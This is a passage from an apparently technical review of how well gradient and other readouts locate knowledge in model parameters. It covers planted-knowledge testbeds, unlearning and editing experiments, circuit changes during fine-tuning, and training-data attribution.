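The neurons that a method identifies for one passage often matter for related passages too. Removing the neurons for one address also made GPT2-XL worse at other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar interference. Some neurons affected both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are too crude to find the neurons specific to a passage, or whether the model really uses the same neurons for several passages and no such specific set exists. Planting several pieces of knowledge in separate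 places in a model would make it easier to tell whether a method can distinguish them.

### Six groups of invented people in one model

Boglioni and colleagues built the LACUNA testbed using two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap. The maskable weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two Transformer blocks.

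They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. For text about a person, they set the gradient to zero outside the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could update every weight. An unlearning method should remove the details of the people in three of the groups and leave alone the details of the people in the other three. We can call the weights of the first three groups the forget weights and those of the other three the retain weights. Each set makes up 15% of the maskable weights, and text about the invented people never updated the remaining 70%.

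Planting knowledge this way is harder than ordinary training. With masks of 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful. Even with 5%, the models recalled fewer details than models trained without masks. A group's 5% is tens of millions of weights for 200 people, so the cause is probably the difficulty of learning through scattered weights rather than a lack of capacity. Boglioni and colleagues therefore kept only details that the model gave correctly when asked. For each of the four kinds of detail, they selected 200 people for the final test, half to forget and half to retain.

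They also checked that the planting had not damaged the models. Accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to that of the original models. The largest change was about 4%, on one benchmark for the 7B model. To test whether the masks had left an obvious trace, they trained a classifier to recognise the masked weights. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing, so a method is unlikely to pass the test just by noticing that some weights look unusual.

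### Where unlearning methods changed the weights

Boglioni and colleagues tested three unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model stop giving certain information. SimNPO trains the model away from the memorised answers and can change any weight. AlphaEdit changes one matrix in each of a few MLP layers, in directions that should not disturb other knowledge. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules where the information to forget and the information to keep seem to differ. A fourth method, OracleGrad, raises the loss on the details to forget and lowers it on the details to keep. The researchers gave OracleGrad the true mask and let it change only the forget weights.

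The researchers scored every weight by how an unlearning method had changed it, then computed the ROC AUC for separating the forget weights from all the others.

| Method | AUC for email addresses, 1B model | Range over both models and all four kinds of detail |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500–0.501 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512–0.516 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.910–0.915 |

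SimNPO's 0.515 is barely better than chance. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, forget weights would make up only about 16% of the top-scoring 15% of weights, compared with 15% of a random selection. Yet SimNPO changed the model's answers a great deal. Afterwards, the 1B model predicted only 17.7% of the tokens in the email addresses correctly. An unlearning method can therefore suppress an answer without concentrating its changes in the weights where training stored it.

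Even the small advantage over chance may not be specific to the people to be forgotten. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the retain weights as targets too, SimNPO's AUC for email addresses on the 1B model was 0.519. If SimNPO changed the forget and retain weights in exactly the same way, the AUC for the forget weights would be 0.5 against the retain weights (15% of all weights) and 0.519 against the unplanted weights (70%). The weighted average is 0.516, almost exactly the AUC reported with only the forget weights as targets. The same calculation comes within about 0.002 of the reported AUC for both models and all four kinds of personal detail. SimNPO's changes seem to be very slightly concentrated in weights that learned personal data, with no sign that they differ between groups of people. The calculation is only an estimate, because the two AUCs may come from different ways of scoring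 the changes.

These scoring rules were generous because someone with only the finished model could not compute them. Some compare each weight with its value before the planting, and others compare the changes with those that the same unlearning method made to a control model. The researchers also credited each method with its best score.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex are at a different disadvantage. The masks are random, so every large matrix contains about the same share of forget weights, and choosing the right module can't raise the AUC. Leaving most weights unchanged also keeps the AUC low, because the unchanged weights are tied. A method that changed all the forget weights in a tenth of the network and no other weights would score only 0.55. Boglioni and colleagues therefore also measured precision within the edited components, but it was no better. This makes the negative result more convincing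 for the choice of individual weights, but it doesn't show much about how well MemFlex chooses modules. Testing that would require masks made of whole neurons and attention heads. Such masks led to similar memorisation in preliminary tests, so this seems feasible.

The researchers gave OracleGrad the location of the planted knowledge, so its score of 0.915 is a check on the measurement. If OracleGrad left every other weight exactly as it was, any forget weight that changed would rank above all of them, and any that didn't would tie with them. An AUC of 0.915 would then mean that at least 17% of the forget weights did not measurably change. When the researchers later trained the edited models on other personal data, those edited by OracleGrad were generally among the least likely to reveal the forgotten details again.

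### What a gradient readout would probably find

These AUCs don't measure how well readouts work. An unlearning method changes weights until the model's answers change, and many different weight changes can do that. A readout ranks the model's weights as they are, so it could rank the forget weights correctly even if unlearning changed other weights.

There is good reason to expect gradient magnitude to fail on LACUNA anyway. In a linear layer, a weight's derivative for one token is the error at its output times its input, so it doesn't directly depend on the weight's own value or history. Weights in the same row share an error, and weights in the same column share an input. Because the masks scatter the permitted weights evenly over rows and columns, the gradients of these weights on a single example should look much like those of their neighbours.

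Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 1) and trains on the example with inputs (1, 1) and target 3, with a mask that lets only w₁ change. When w₁ reaches 1, the output is 2 and both derivatives are −1. Both weights are then 1, so neither gradient magnitude nor weight times gradient can distinguish them, even though only w₁ changed during training. Methods that follow training have an advantage here because they can compare the weights with their starting values.

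In a large model, weight times gradient might do slightly better than chance, because training pushed each permitted weight in a direction that lowers the loss, but the push is probably small compared with the weight's existing value. INJ is easier because its training changes whole columns, so many small changes can add up in one neuron's score, and the rest of the model stays fixed. This may be one reason why methods found half of the planted neurons in INJ. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models and masks, so researchers could test the prediction about weight times gradient.

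### Permitted weights, used weights and needed weights

Some permitted weights may contribute nothing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this for INJ and tried to reduce the problem by planting sentences in fewer neurons, so that the model would have to use a larger share of them. The methods did find a larger share of the planted neurons at 0.1% than at 1%. In the largest model, when Hard Concrete picked as many neurons as there were targets, its share rose from 36.8% at 1% to 46.4% at 0.1%. This would be expected if many of the permitted neurons in the 1% version did little, but stronger changes to each neuron could also explain it.

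LACUNA's masks are also too coarse to show which weights hold one person's phone number, because each mask covers 200 people. Training on ordinary text also updated the forget and retain weights, so some of them may have changed mainly for reasons unrelated to the invented people.

Weights outside the mask can be just as necessary as those inside it. In a network that computes b × max(0, ax), where only b may learn, the planted location is b, but setting a to zero also makes the output zero. A readout that flags a for its large removal effect correctly identifies a weight the network needs, but it is marked wrong because a is outside the mask. The same problem occurs in LACUNA, where the personal data never updated the last two blocks directly, yet every answer has to pass through them. Boglioni and colleagues also trained small additions to those blocks so that the models would answer questions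 about people in the expected form.

Other weights can also come to depend on the ones that hold the planted knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model in which repeated stories could update only certain MLP neurons and all other stories could update only the rest. Removing the neurons reserved for the repeated stories raised the loss on new stories, even though only the repeated stories had trained those neurons, and the damage grew as training went on. The researchers attribute this to the other neurons adapting to the reserved ones during training. LACUNA lets ordinary text update every weight, so the separation is not complete, but its unmasked weights still train alongside the planted knowledge and may adapt to it in a similar way.

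### Planted and natural storage

A method that works on planted knowledge may not work on knowledge that a model acquired normally. LACUNA's training mixture contained about 3.4 billion tokens about the invented people, nearly 3 million per person, whereas a real private individual's phone number might appear on a handful of web pages. LACUNA also planted the knowledge in a random 5% of the weights, but ordinary training can use whichever weights suit the material.

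An experiment by Ghosal and colleagues suggests that the kind of text affects how cleanly it can be erased. They trained models on 20,000 short children's stories and 100 items repeated 128 times. In one version the items were ordinary stories, and in the other they contained strings of random tokens. Removing neurons identified with integrated gradients erased the random strings very effectively and did little other damage. The repeated stories were harder to erase, and removing them did more harm to the model's general ability. The researchers conclude that a model memorises natural text partly with the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. *Guess or Recall?*, a 2025 study of memorisation, similarly reports that earlier work found memorised paragraphs to depend on many triggers, which are spread through the text and entangled with general abilities. In LACUNA, however, all four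 kinds of detail gave nearly the same AUCs, even though the driver's licence numbers may be more like the random strings and the birth cities more like ordinary language.

Natural storage also seems to extend over many layers. In GPT2-XL, removing neurons from 47 layers erased a passage much more effectively than removing the same total number from any single layer. The one exception was a layer near the bottom, where removing neurons damaged every passage. Random masks also cover many layers, but the weights they select bear no relation to the computation that the model already performs.

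Once a planted location has begun to handle a topic, ordinary training apparently tends to keep using it, so the location may become less artificial as training continues. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that the word "California" could update only one dimension of its internal signals in certain layers. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although no mask applied to those words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a related effect when some data that should have been masked was not. The unmasked examples still mostly updated the designated parameters, and less of their information leaked into other parameters in larger models than in smaller ones.

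Ghosal and colleagues planted knowledge less rigidly. They gave each repeated passage its own neurons, which were active only when the model trained on that passage, and let the shared neurons learn from it too. Training on other text tends to overwrite what the shared neurons have memorised, while the passage's own neurons are protected. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the passages' own neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages. Some of the memorised text evidently stayed in the shared neurons, so this method shows where the text is stored less exactly than a mask does, but it lets the model learn more naturally.

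## Evidence from editing and unlearning at the selected parameters

Someone who wants to delete a phone number from a model needs to know where to change the model, which may not be where training stored the number. Many editing and unlearning methods assume that the two places are the same. They locate a behaviour, change only the parameters found, and leave the others alone. The reasoning has four premises:

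1. A limited set of parameters produces the behaviour.
2. The readout finds that set.
3. Changing the set alters the behaviour with less damage to everything else than changing other parameters would.
4. The set remains the right one while the edit is changing the model.

Testing this requires the same edit at other parameters and a measure of the damage, since an edit that forgets more usually harms more.

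The two-weight model shows when the reasoning holds. Suppose training raises w₂ from 0 to 1 and leaves w₁ at 2, so the output on (1, 1) rises from 2 to 3, and we want to undo the change. Returning w₂ to 0 restores the old output on every input. Lowering w₁ to 1 restores it on (1, 1), but the output on (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1 and the output on (0, 1) stays at 1 instead of returning to 0. Now suppose the model has a third weight whose input always equals x₂. Lowering that weight by 1 also restores the old output on every input, so an edit can succeed at a weight that training didn't change. A large network could resemble either the two-weight or the three-weight model.

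### Editing a fact away from where tracing finds it

Hase and colleagues tested whether facts are easiest to edit where causal tracing finds them. They mainly used ROME, which changes one matrix in a chosen MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a new, false answer, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. For each fact, they edited GPT-J at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.82 scores 0.8.

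The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and tracing explained a further 0.1%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with four editing methods each. Across these 16 combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most closely linked to editing success when the edit made the model give the right answer to a scrambled prompt, which is nearly what tracing itself does. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better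 than choosing the layer by tracing.

Their explanation is that a Transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

The result applies only partly to gradient readouts. Causal tracing measures where information about the answer travels in the model's internal signals, while a gradient is closer to editing because it predicts how a small change to a weight will affect the loss. Hase and colleagues did not test a gradient readout, and they compared whole layers, not individual weights. Still, their result undermines the inference from "the fact is stored here" to "we should change it here", whichever method found the location.

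### Unlearning at the true location

Tracing might have found the wrong parameters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing which parameters would be updated to learn some of the facts. They used 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors and two language models, LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They first fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on 90% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining 10% while updating only a random tenth of its value vectors, each of which holds the output weights of one MLP neuron.

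Next, they made the model unlearn this last 10% in two ways. One changed only the planted vectors, and the other changed an equal number of randomly chosen vectors outside the planted set. The starting model, the data and the training objective were the same in both.

Comparing methods at an arbitrary stopping point could favour one that did less damage because it caused less forgetting. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, measured forgetting and retention for each blend, and computed the area under the curve. Both measures depend on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The table gives average areas over five random seeds, and higher is better.

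| Unlearning objective | LLaMA, planted vectors | LLaMA, other vectors | OLMo, planted vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answers less likely (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Treat the answers as bad responses (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Scramble internal signals (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

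The planted vectors did better in four comparisons and worse in four, and no difference was statistically significant. With five seeds, the experiment could have missed an advantage of about 0.02, but a large advantage seems unlikely.

These objectives specify only what the model should output or roughly what should happen to its internal signals, so they might not take advantage of a correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective, which pushed the output of every MLP layer towards the value it had before the model saw the unwanted data. The random vectors could reproduce those values about as well as the planted ones could, apparently by cancelling the planted vectors' contribution, much as the third weight cancels the change in w₂.

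This is strong evidence against the third premise under these conditions, but the sets of vectors were large. A tenth of LLaMA's value vectors contains nearly 190 million weights, so there are many ways to adjust them to counteract 400 questions and answers. A much smaller set might not be enough. In the experiment on memorised paragraphs, changing the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked, but changing a random 0.1% did not.

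The location could also affect how long the forgetting lasts, as it seemed to in tests by Boglioni and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues measured forgetting only right after unlearning.

### Attribution scores against random sets

Lee and colleagues also tested three existing ways of choosing value vectors in models that had learned all the data normally. Activations and MemFlex are the methods from the planting experiments. WAGLE, which Jia and colleagues published in 2024, starts from weight times gradient on the examples to forget and subtracts a penalty for likely interference with the examples to keep. Lee and colleagues used each method to choose 10% of the vectors, then unlearned with the NPO objective. The last two columns compare forgetting when the model keeps 95% of its original ability. Values closer to zero are better.

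| Choice of vectors | LLaMA, area | OLMo, area | LLaMA, forgetting | OLMo, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three seeds) | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

The random sets did best in every column. On OLMo, their lead in area was at least 0.04, while the standard deviation across the random runs was 0.001. One possible reason is that high-scoring vectors also matter for knowledge the model should keep, so changing them does more harm.

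WAGLE was designed to score single weights, and averaging its scores over a whole vector may weaken it, because scores of opposite sign cancel. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with single weights on LLaMA, updating the top-scoring 80% as in the original procedure. The area was 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for a random 80%, and the model again forgot less with WAGLE at 95% of its original ability. But this comparison is a weak test of the choice of weights, because two unrelated sets of 80% share about 64% of all the weights. In two variants, one with 5% of the vectors and one with the RMU objective, WAGLE's area was 0.005 larger than that of random choice, but the model still forgot less with WAGLE at the fixed level of ability.

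### Resetting the selected parameters

Random sets did less well in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024), where the researchers erased the selected parameters before retraining them. Their method for image networks, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), scores each weight by the magnitude of weight times gradient on the examples to forget, and each channel by the average of its highest-scoring weights. DEL resets the top channels to new starting values, then trains them and the output layer on the remaining data.

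Unlearning should ideally produce a network that behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten examples, so the standard for comparison was a network retrained from scratch without them. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the examples to forget made up a tenth of the training set and came from two classes. With 30% of the parameters selected, DEL's accuracy on these examples was within 0.4 points of the retrained network's, while methods that could change every parameter differed from it by 1.5 to 5.6 points. DEL's accuracy on new images was 2.2 points lower than the retrained network's.

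A further experiment compared the chosen parameters with the same number of random ones in each layer. It selected 16% of the parameters in three ways and applied the same reset and retraining each time. All figures are differences from the retrained network.

| How the parameters were chosen | Excess accuracy on forgotten examples, chosen / random (points) | Loss of accuracy on new images, chosen / random (points) |
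|---|---|---|
| Channels that change a prediction, one at a time | 13.3 / 18.6 | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| Single weights with the largest gradients | 8.3 / 13.3 | 3.5 / 1.9 |
| DEL | 2.9 / 8.6 | 2.6 / 1.9 |

Changing the chosen parameters brought the network 5 to 6 points closer to the standard on the forgotten examples than changing random sets of equal size, but did slightly more damage to performance on new images. A larger random set might have done as well at forgetting. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that their method succeeds "due to pinpointing critical parameters".

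Critical parameters need not be specific to the forgotten examples. When those examples came from all ten classes, accuracy differed from the retrained network's by 0.7 points with DEL, 1.3 points when channels were chosen by weight size alone, and 1.7 points when they were chosen using gradients from the whole training set. Much of DEL's advantage there probably comes from choosing channels that matter to the network in general. When the examples came from two classes, the difference was 1.6 points with DEL and 2.5 points with gradients from the whole training set. DEL's lead in that case is too small to rely on, because its accuracy was 1.6 points below the retrained network's with a 15% budget but 2.9 points above it with a 16% budget.

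The difference between DEL and the planting experiment may be explained by what each one does to the selected parameters. NPO trains on the unwanted answers, so it can learn to counteract them using whichever parameters it is allowed to change. DEL never trains on the forgotten examples after the reset, so it can't learn to oppose them. It has to destroy what the network uses to recognise them, which makes the choice of parameters more important. Image classification and language modelling also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test that applies both kinds of unlearning to the same planted knowledge.

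*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports another favourable result from destroying parameters in language models. It identifies hundreds of "concept vectors", sets of parameters that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. The vectors were not found using per-example gradients, so the result is stronger evidence that locating the right parameters helps than that gradient readouts can locate them.

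### Locations that change during training

An edit that takes many steps changes the model, so parameters chosen at the start may not be the best ones later. For example, suppose a network computes b × max(0, ax), with a = 1 and b = 0, and is trained on an example with input 1 and target 2. The error is −2, so the derivative is −2 for b and 0 for a. One step at a learning rate of 0.25 raises b to 0.5. The error is then −1.5 and the derivative for a is −0.75. A method that selected parameters before this step would have frozen a, but ordinary training would start changing it at the next step.

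In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. At intervals, they extracted the circuit for a task, meaning the weight matrices and connections that most affect the model's output on that task. The circuits kept changing during fine-tuning, generally more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers. They changed even for question sets the model had answered perfectly at the start.

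Some of this movement is probably noise in finding the circuits. When the researchers extracted pairs of circuits from the same model using different samples of a task's data, the two circuits' rank correlation in the attention layers was only 0.45 to 0.53 for three tasks that the model initially did badly. Two circuits from different stages of training would therefore differ considerably even if the model had not changed.

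The researchers then fine-tuned only the 800 components in the original circuit and compared this with fine-tuning 800 random components drawn from attention and MLP matrices in the same proportions. Both gave better accuracy than fine-tuning the whole model, but the circuit had no clear advantage over the random set. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000 for arithmetic, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with the circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random components. Training fewer parameters therefore seems to have helped regardless of which ones were chosen.

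Chen and colleagues suggest that localization looks more successful in unlearning because factual knowledge depends mostly on MLP layers, whose circuits change less. When they unlearned biology questions, the model's error rate was 73.6% with the located components and 71.6% with random ones. Its accuracy on a second task, which it was supposed to retain, was 45.7% with the located components and 44.1% with random ones. When they unlearned completing repeated patterns, which depends more on attention, the error rates were 95.5% with the located components and 95.2% with random ones. The larger difference on the biology questions fits their explanation, but two points on one dataset is weak evidence. Guessing on these four-option questions would give an error rate of 75%, so there was also little room for a larger difference.

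Better evidence that timing matters comes from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit from the result, and then trained only that circuit in the original model. On arithmetic, this gave higher accuracy than training the circuit found before fine-tuning. The method is impractical because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first, but the result suggests that the right components to train can differ before and after training.

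The researchers also suggest that gradients have "foresight", because circuits moved less when gradient methods had chosen the components. The distance was 1.31 for WAGLE and 1.29 for another gradient method, compared with 1.55 for one of the circuit methods. But random sets of components of various sizes gave distances from 1.21 to 1.41 on the same task. These figures therefore don't show that gradients help predict where training will go, although they may well do so, at least for the next few steps.

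### A model trained to describe weight updates

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) developed a different kind of readout, which describes in words what a model learned from a weight update. The Reader is a copy of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model. For each of thousands of facts and behaviours, the researchers trained a temporary copy of the original model on eight question-answer pairs and kept only the resulting change in weights. They added this change to the Reader's weights, asked the Reader what it had just learned, and trained it to produce the right description. The question contained no hint about the topic, so the information had to come from the weights. The researchers discarded updates from copies that had failed to learn their fact or behaviour.

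A quarter of the training cases were controls. Half of these added nothing to the Reader's weights and half added random noise. In both cases, the correct response was that there was nothing new to report. The controls discourage invented descriptions, but a Reader could learn to recognise an empty or random update without learning to describe a real one.

The main test used 100 facts and 100 behaviours that were not used to train the Reader. The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each update, and at least one was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. The success rate for a single attempt must be lower, and someone with an unfamiliar update would not know which of the 100 descriptions, if any, was right.

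Even so, the Reader extracts some information from the updates. The researchers measured its loss on the correct description with the matching update, with another update of the same type, and with no update. Compared with no update, the matching update lowered the loss by 0.223 per token and the other update lowered it by 0.097. The difference of 0.126 is specific to the matching update. Over a 20-token description, it would make the correct text about 12 times as likely. But if the text's probability rose from one in a billion to 12 in a billion, the Reader would still almost never produce it in 100 attempts.

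### Choosing rows from a description

The researchers next used the Reader to choose parameters in the original model. They wrote a description of an update that had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, then computed the gradient of the description's loss with respect to the Reader's weights. The Reader and the original model have matching parameters, so each component of the gradient corresponds to a particular parameter in the original.

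The units were rows of weight matrices, about 2.1 million in all. The researchers shortlisted 50,000 rows with large gradients for the target description relative to control descriptions. They multiplied each row's original weights by the corresponding gradients and added up the products. They then set the 10,445 rows with the most negative sums (0.5% of all rows) to zero.

The original model refused 57.9% of harmful prompts. Rows chosen with a description of an update that made the model more likely to refuse raised this to 64.1%, and rows chosen with the opposite description lowered it to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model did not separate the two directions, so training the Reader seems to have helped. The researchers report that most of the other baselines, including random rows, also failed to distinguish them.

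With 1,253 harmful prompts, the rise is about three standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent, while the fall is slightly more than one. These standard errors account for variation between prompts but not between possible sets of rows. The researchers identified refusals by looking for fixed phrases. They did not measure how the edited models responded to harmless prompts, so the model may have become more likely to refuse everything.

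The direction of the effect is also puzzling. The chosen rows had the most negative sums of weight times gradient, so by the first-order estimate, removing them should raise the loss on the target description and make it less likely. But the model refused more often. Removing whole rows may be too large a change for this estimate, as it was for Datta and colleagues' extreme weights. A model's probability of describing an update as safety training may also be a poor predictor of how often it refuses. The selected rows could still be related to refusal, but the method's success at predicting the direction is hard to explain.

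In other experiments, the researchers adjusted rows along the gradient instead of deleting them. This raised the score on a tool-use benchmark from 41.7% to 44.6%, compared with 42.8% when they put the description in the prompt. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on each of two mathematics tests, although the model's reasoning contained about twice as many signs of backtracking. The researchers didn't adjust random rows for comparison in any of these experiments, so the results can't show that the choice of rows mattered.

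The Reader could still plausibly select useful rows while describing updates badly. Describing an unknown update requires finding the right fact or behaviour among an enormous number of possibilities and stating it completely, whereas selecting rows starts from a description a person has written. The gradients need only be related to the behaviour on average over thousands of rows, so many individual choices can be wrong. "Refuse unsafe requests" is also a much broader target than a particular scientific fact. Comparing the selected rows with many random sets matched for layer and weight size, on both harmful and harmless prompts, would show how much useful information the gradients contain.

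## Evidence from retraining and from tracing training data

Editing starts from a finished model, so it can't show what a training example did to the weights. The most direct way to find out is to train the model twice, once with the example and once with other text in its place, and compare the results. Each comparison takes full training runs, and it isolates the example's effect only if nothing else differs between them. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the difference with influence functions and similar methods.

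### One row of one batch

Speck and Shepard measured the difference directly at a small scale. They trained 32 GPT-2 language models, each with 124 million parameters, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each of eight random seeds fixed the starting weights and the order of the data for four models. The four models with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights until step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate peaked. At that step, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the four models. The new row contained a 194-token passage inside a longer fixed text. One model's passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another's was about an invented Beatles pianist, and the third's was random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original row.

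The researchers tested whether a model had learned its Beatles passage by comparing its loss on that passage with the loss of the model that had read the other Beatles passage. The table shows the average benefit per token.

| | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit 50 steps after reading | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Benefit at the end of training | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| Smallest final benefit with an 80% chance of detection | 0.025 | 0.079 |

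After 50 steps, the benefit was present for all eight seeds. A reduction of 0.039 in the loss means the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average. At the end of training, there was no detectable benefit for either passage.

The evidence that the models lost what they had learned comes mainly from the invented pianist. If the earlier benefit for the pianist had lasted in full, the experiment would probably have detected it. For the real drummer, the final measurement was too noisy to detect even the whole of the earlier benefit reliably. Even for the pianist, the models could have kept as much as 70% of the earlier benefit, because the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.009 to 0.028 for the final benefit. The researchers describe these measurements as exploratory because they added them after planning the study.

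Meanwhile, the weights kept moving away from the twin's. For the models trained on text about the pianist, the average distance grew from 1.4 after 50 steps to 237 at the end, with most of the increase in the first half of training.

The researchers also tested whether a model and its twin had become different kinds of solution. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss of the mixture rose above the straight line between the two models' losses. The rise was 0.15 on average, compared with 4.9 for two models with different seeds. By this measure the models were only 3% as far apart as models with different seeds, compared with the 44% mentioned earlier for the distance between their weights. (The 44% is a lower bound, because the different order of neurons in models with different seeds inflates the distance between them.)

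The content of the passage made no detectable difference to these results. The planned comparison was between the real and the invented musician. The rise in loss differed by 0.007 between the two, and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was 0.032. On new text, the models' losses differed by 0.0004, and the smallest detectable difference was 0.0013.

### Crediting an early example with the final weights

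Random characters moved the weights as far as either Beatles passage did, to within 2%. Most of the displacement probably arose because later training amplified a tiny initial difference, whatever text had caused it. So if we rank parameters by how much their final values differ between the twin and the model trained on the passage about the pianist, the top parameters may not be where the model stores that passage.

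A small part of the displacement could be specific to the passage even when the distances are equal. Finding it would require a control, such as retraining with several unrelated texts in the same row and looking for parameters that move only when the passage is there. Averaging the differences over seeds would not help much, because neurons don't correspond from one seed to another.

Path attribution avoids this error because it credits an example only with the movement its own gradient caused. But the credit stays the same even if later training undoes the effect. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (2, 0) and trains on inputs (0, 1) with target 1, then on the same inputs with target 0, at a learning rate of 1. The first example raises w₂ to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. On the original example's inputs, path attribution credits the first with adding 1 to the output and the second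 with subtracting 1. As with the duplicate examples earlier, training without the first example would have given the same final weights.

An ideal TracIn score would similarly credit the passage about the pianist with lowering the loss on itself, even though most or all of that reduction may have disappeared by the end of training. Readouts that use only the finished model can detect less in such a case, because an example used once, early in training, may leave almost no usable trace in the model.

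These results come from one model size and one early exposure at the highest learning rate. The effect of an example near the end of training has less time to fade, and repetition can make an effect last, as it did when Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details using millions of tokens per person. Speck and Shepard's experiment is therefore a reason to doubt claims about a single early example, but it doesn't show that the effects of all examples fade.

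### Which gradients identify influential data

Conversely, we can ask which parameters' gradients best identify the training examples behind an output. TracIn adds up products of gradients over all the parameters with equal weight, but some parameters might provide better evidence than others.

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, tested this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 paintings in two styles by training 25.5 million added parameters. They divided these parameters into 128 groups and used each group's gradients separately to trace generated images to training images. For each group they computed the linear datamodeling score, which compares predictions based on this tracing with the outputs of retrained models.

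Groups in the two best blocks of the network, both in the half that builds up the image, had an average score of about 0.056, much higher than in other blocks. Groups that produce the output of attention layers scored higher than those that compute the queries, keys and values in the layers that attend to the text prompt. All the groups together scored 0.227, so even the better groups were weak on their own.

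Li and colleagues then learned a weight for each group, so that

score of a training example = Σⱼ wⱼ × (product of the two gradients within group j).

Nobody knows the true influence of each training example, so the method has no correct answers to learn from. It chooses the weights that maximise

average of the k highest scores / √(sum of all the squared scores).

This favours groups for which a few training examples stand out. Suppose there are four training examples and k is 1. One group's scores for them are (3, 0, 0, 0) and another's are (1, −1, 1, −1). Adding the groups with equal weight gives (4, −1, 1, −1), and the ratio is 4/√19, or 0.92. Using only the first group gives a ratio of 3/3 = 1, so the method would reduce the weight of the second.

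The justification assumes that each group gives a noisy measurement of the true influence. If the noise is independent between groups, the best weight for a group is proportional to its sensitivity to the true influence divided by the variance of its noise. If two groups are equally sensitive but one has noise with twice the standard deviation, that group should get a quarter of the other's weight, so a group can have a high weight just because its noise is low.

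The objective doesn't measure whether the examples that stand out are influential, so the gains need an independent test. The researchers used separate data for training the model, learning the weights and measuring the result. The table shows some of the datamodeling scores. TRAK and EKFAC both correct approximately for the curvature of the loss, and DAS was designed for image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

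| Model and data | Tracing method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text | TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text | EKFAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | TracIn | 0.176 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion, paintings | DAS | 0.305 | 0.316 |

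Learned weights improved every method in every setting, though the gain for DAS was about as large as its margin of error. They also helped on a different test, in which the researchers trained GPT-2 for one more step on the 128 training examples that a method ranked highest for a text. With TracIn, the learned weights increased the resulting improvement on that text from 4.66% to 5.60%. The two tests rank the methods differently. EKFAC predicted retrained models better than TRAK did, but the examples TRAK chose were more useful for the extra step. This is reasonable because an example's effect on the present model can differ from its effect during training.

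### What a high weight means
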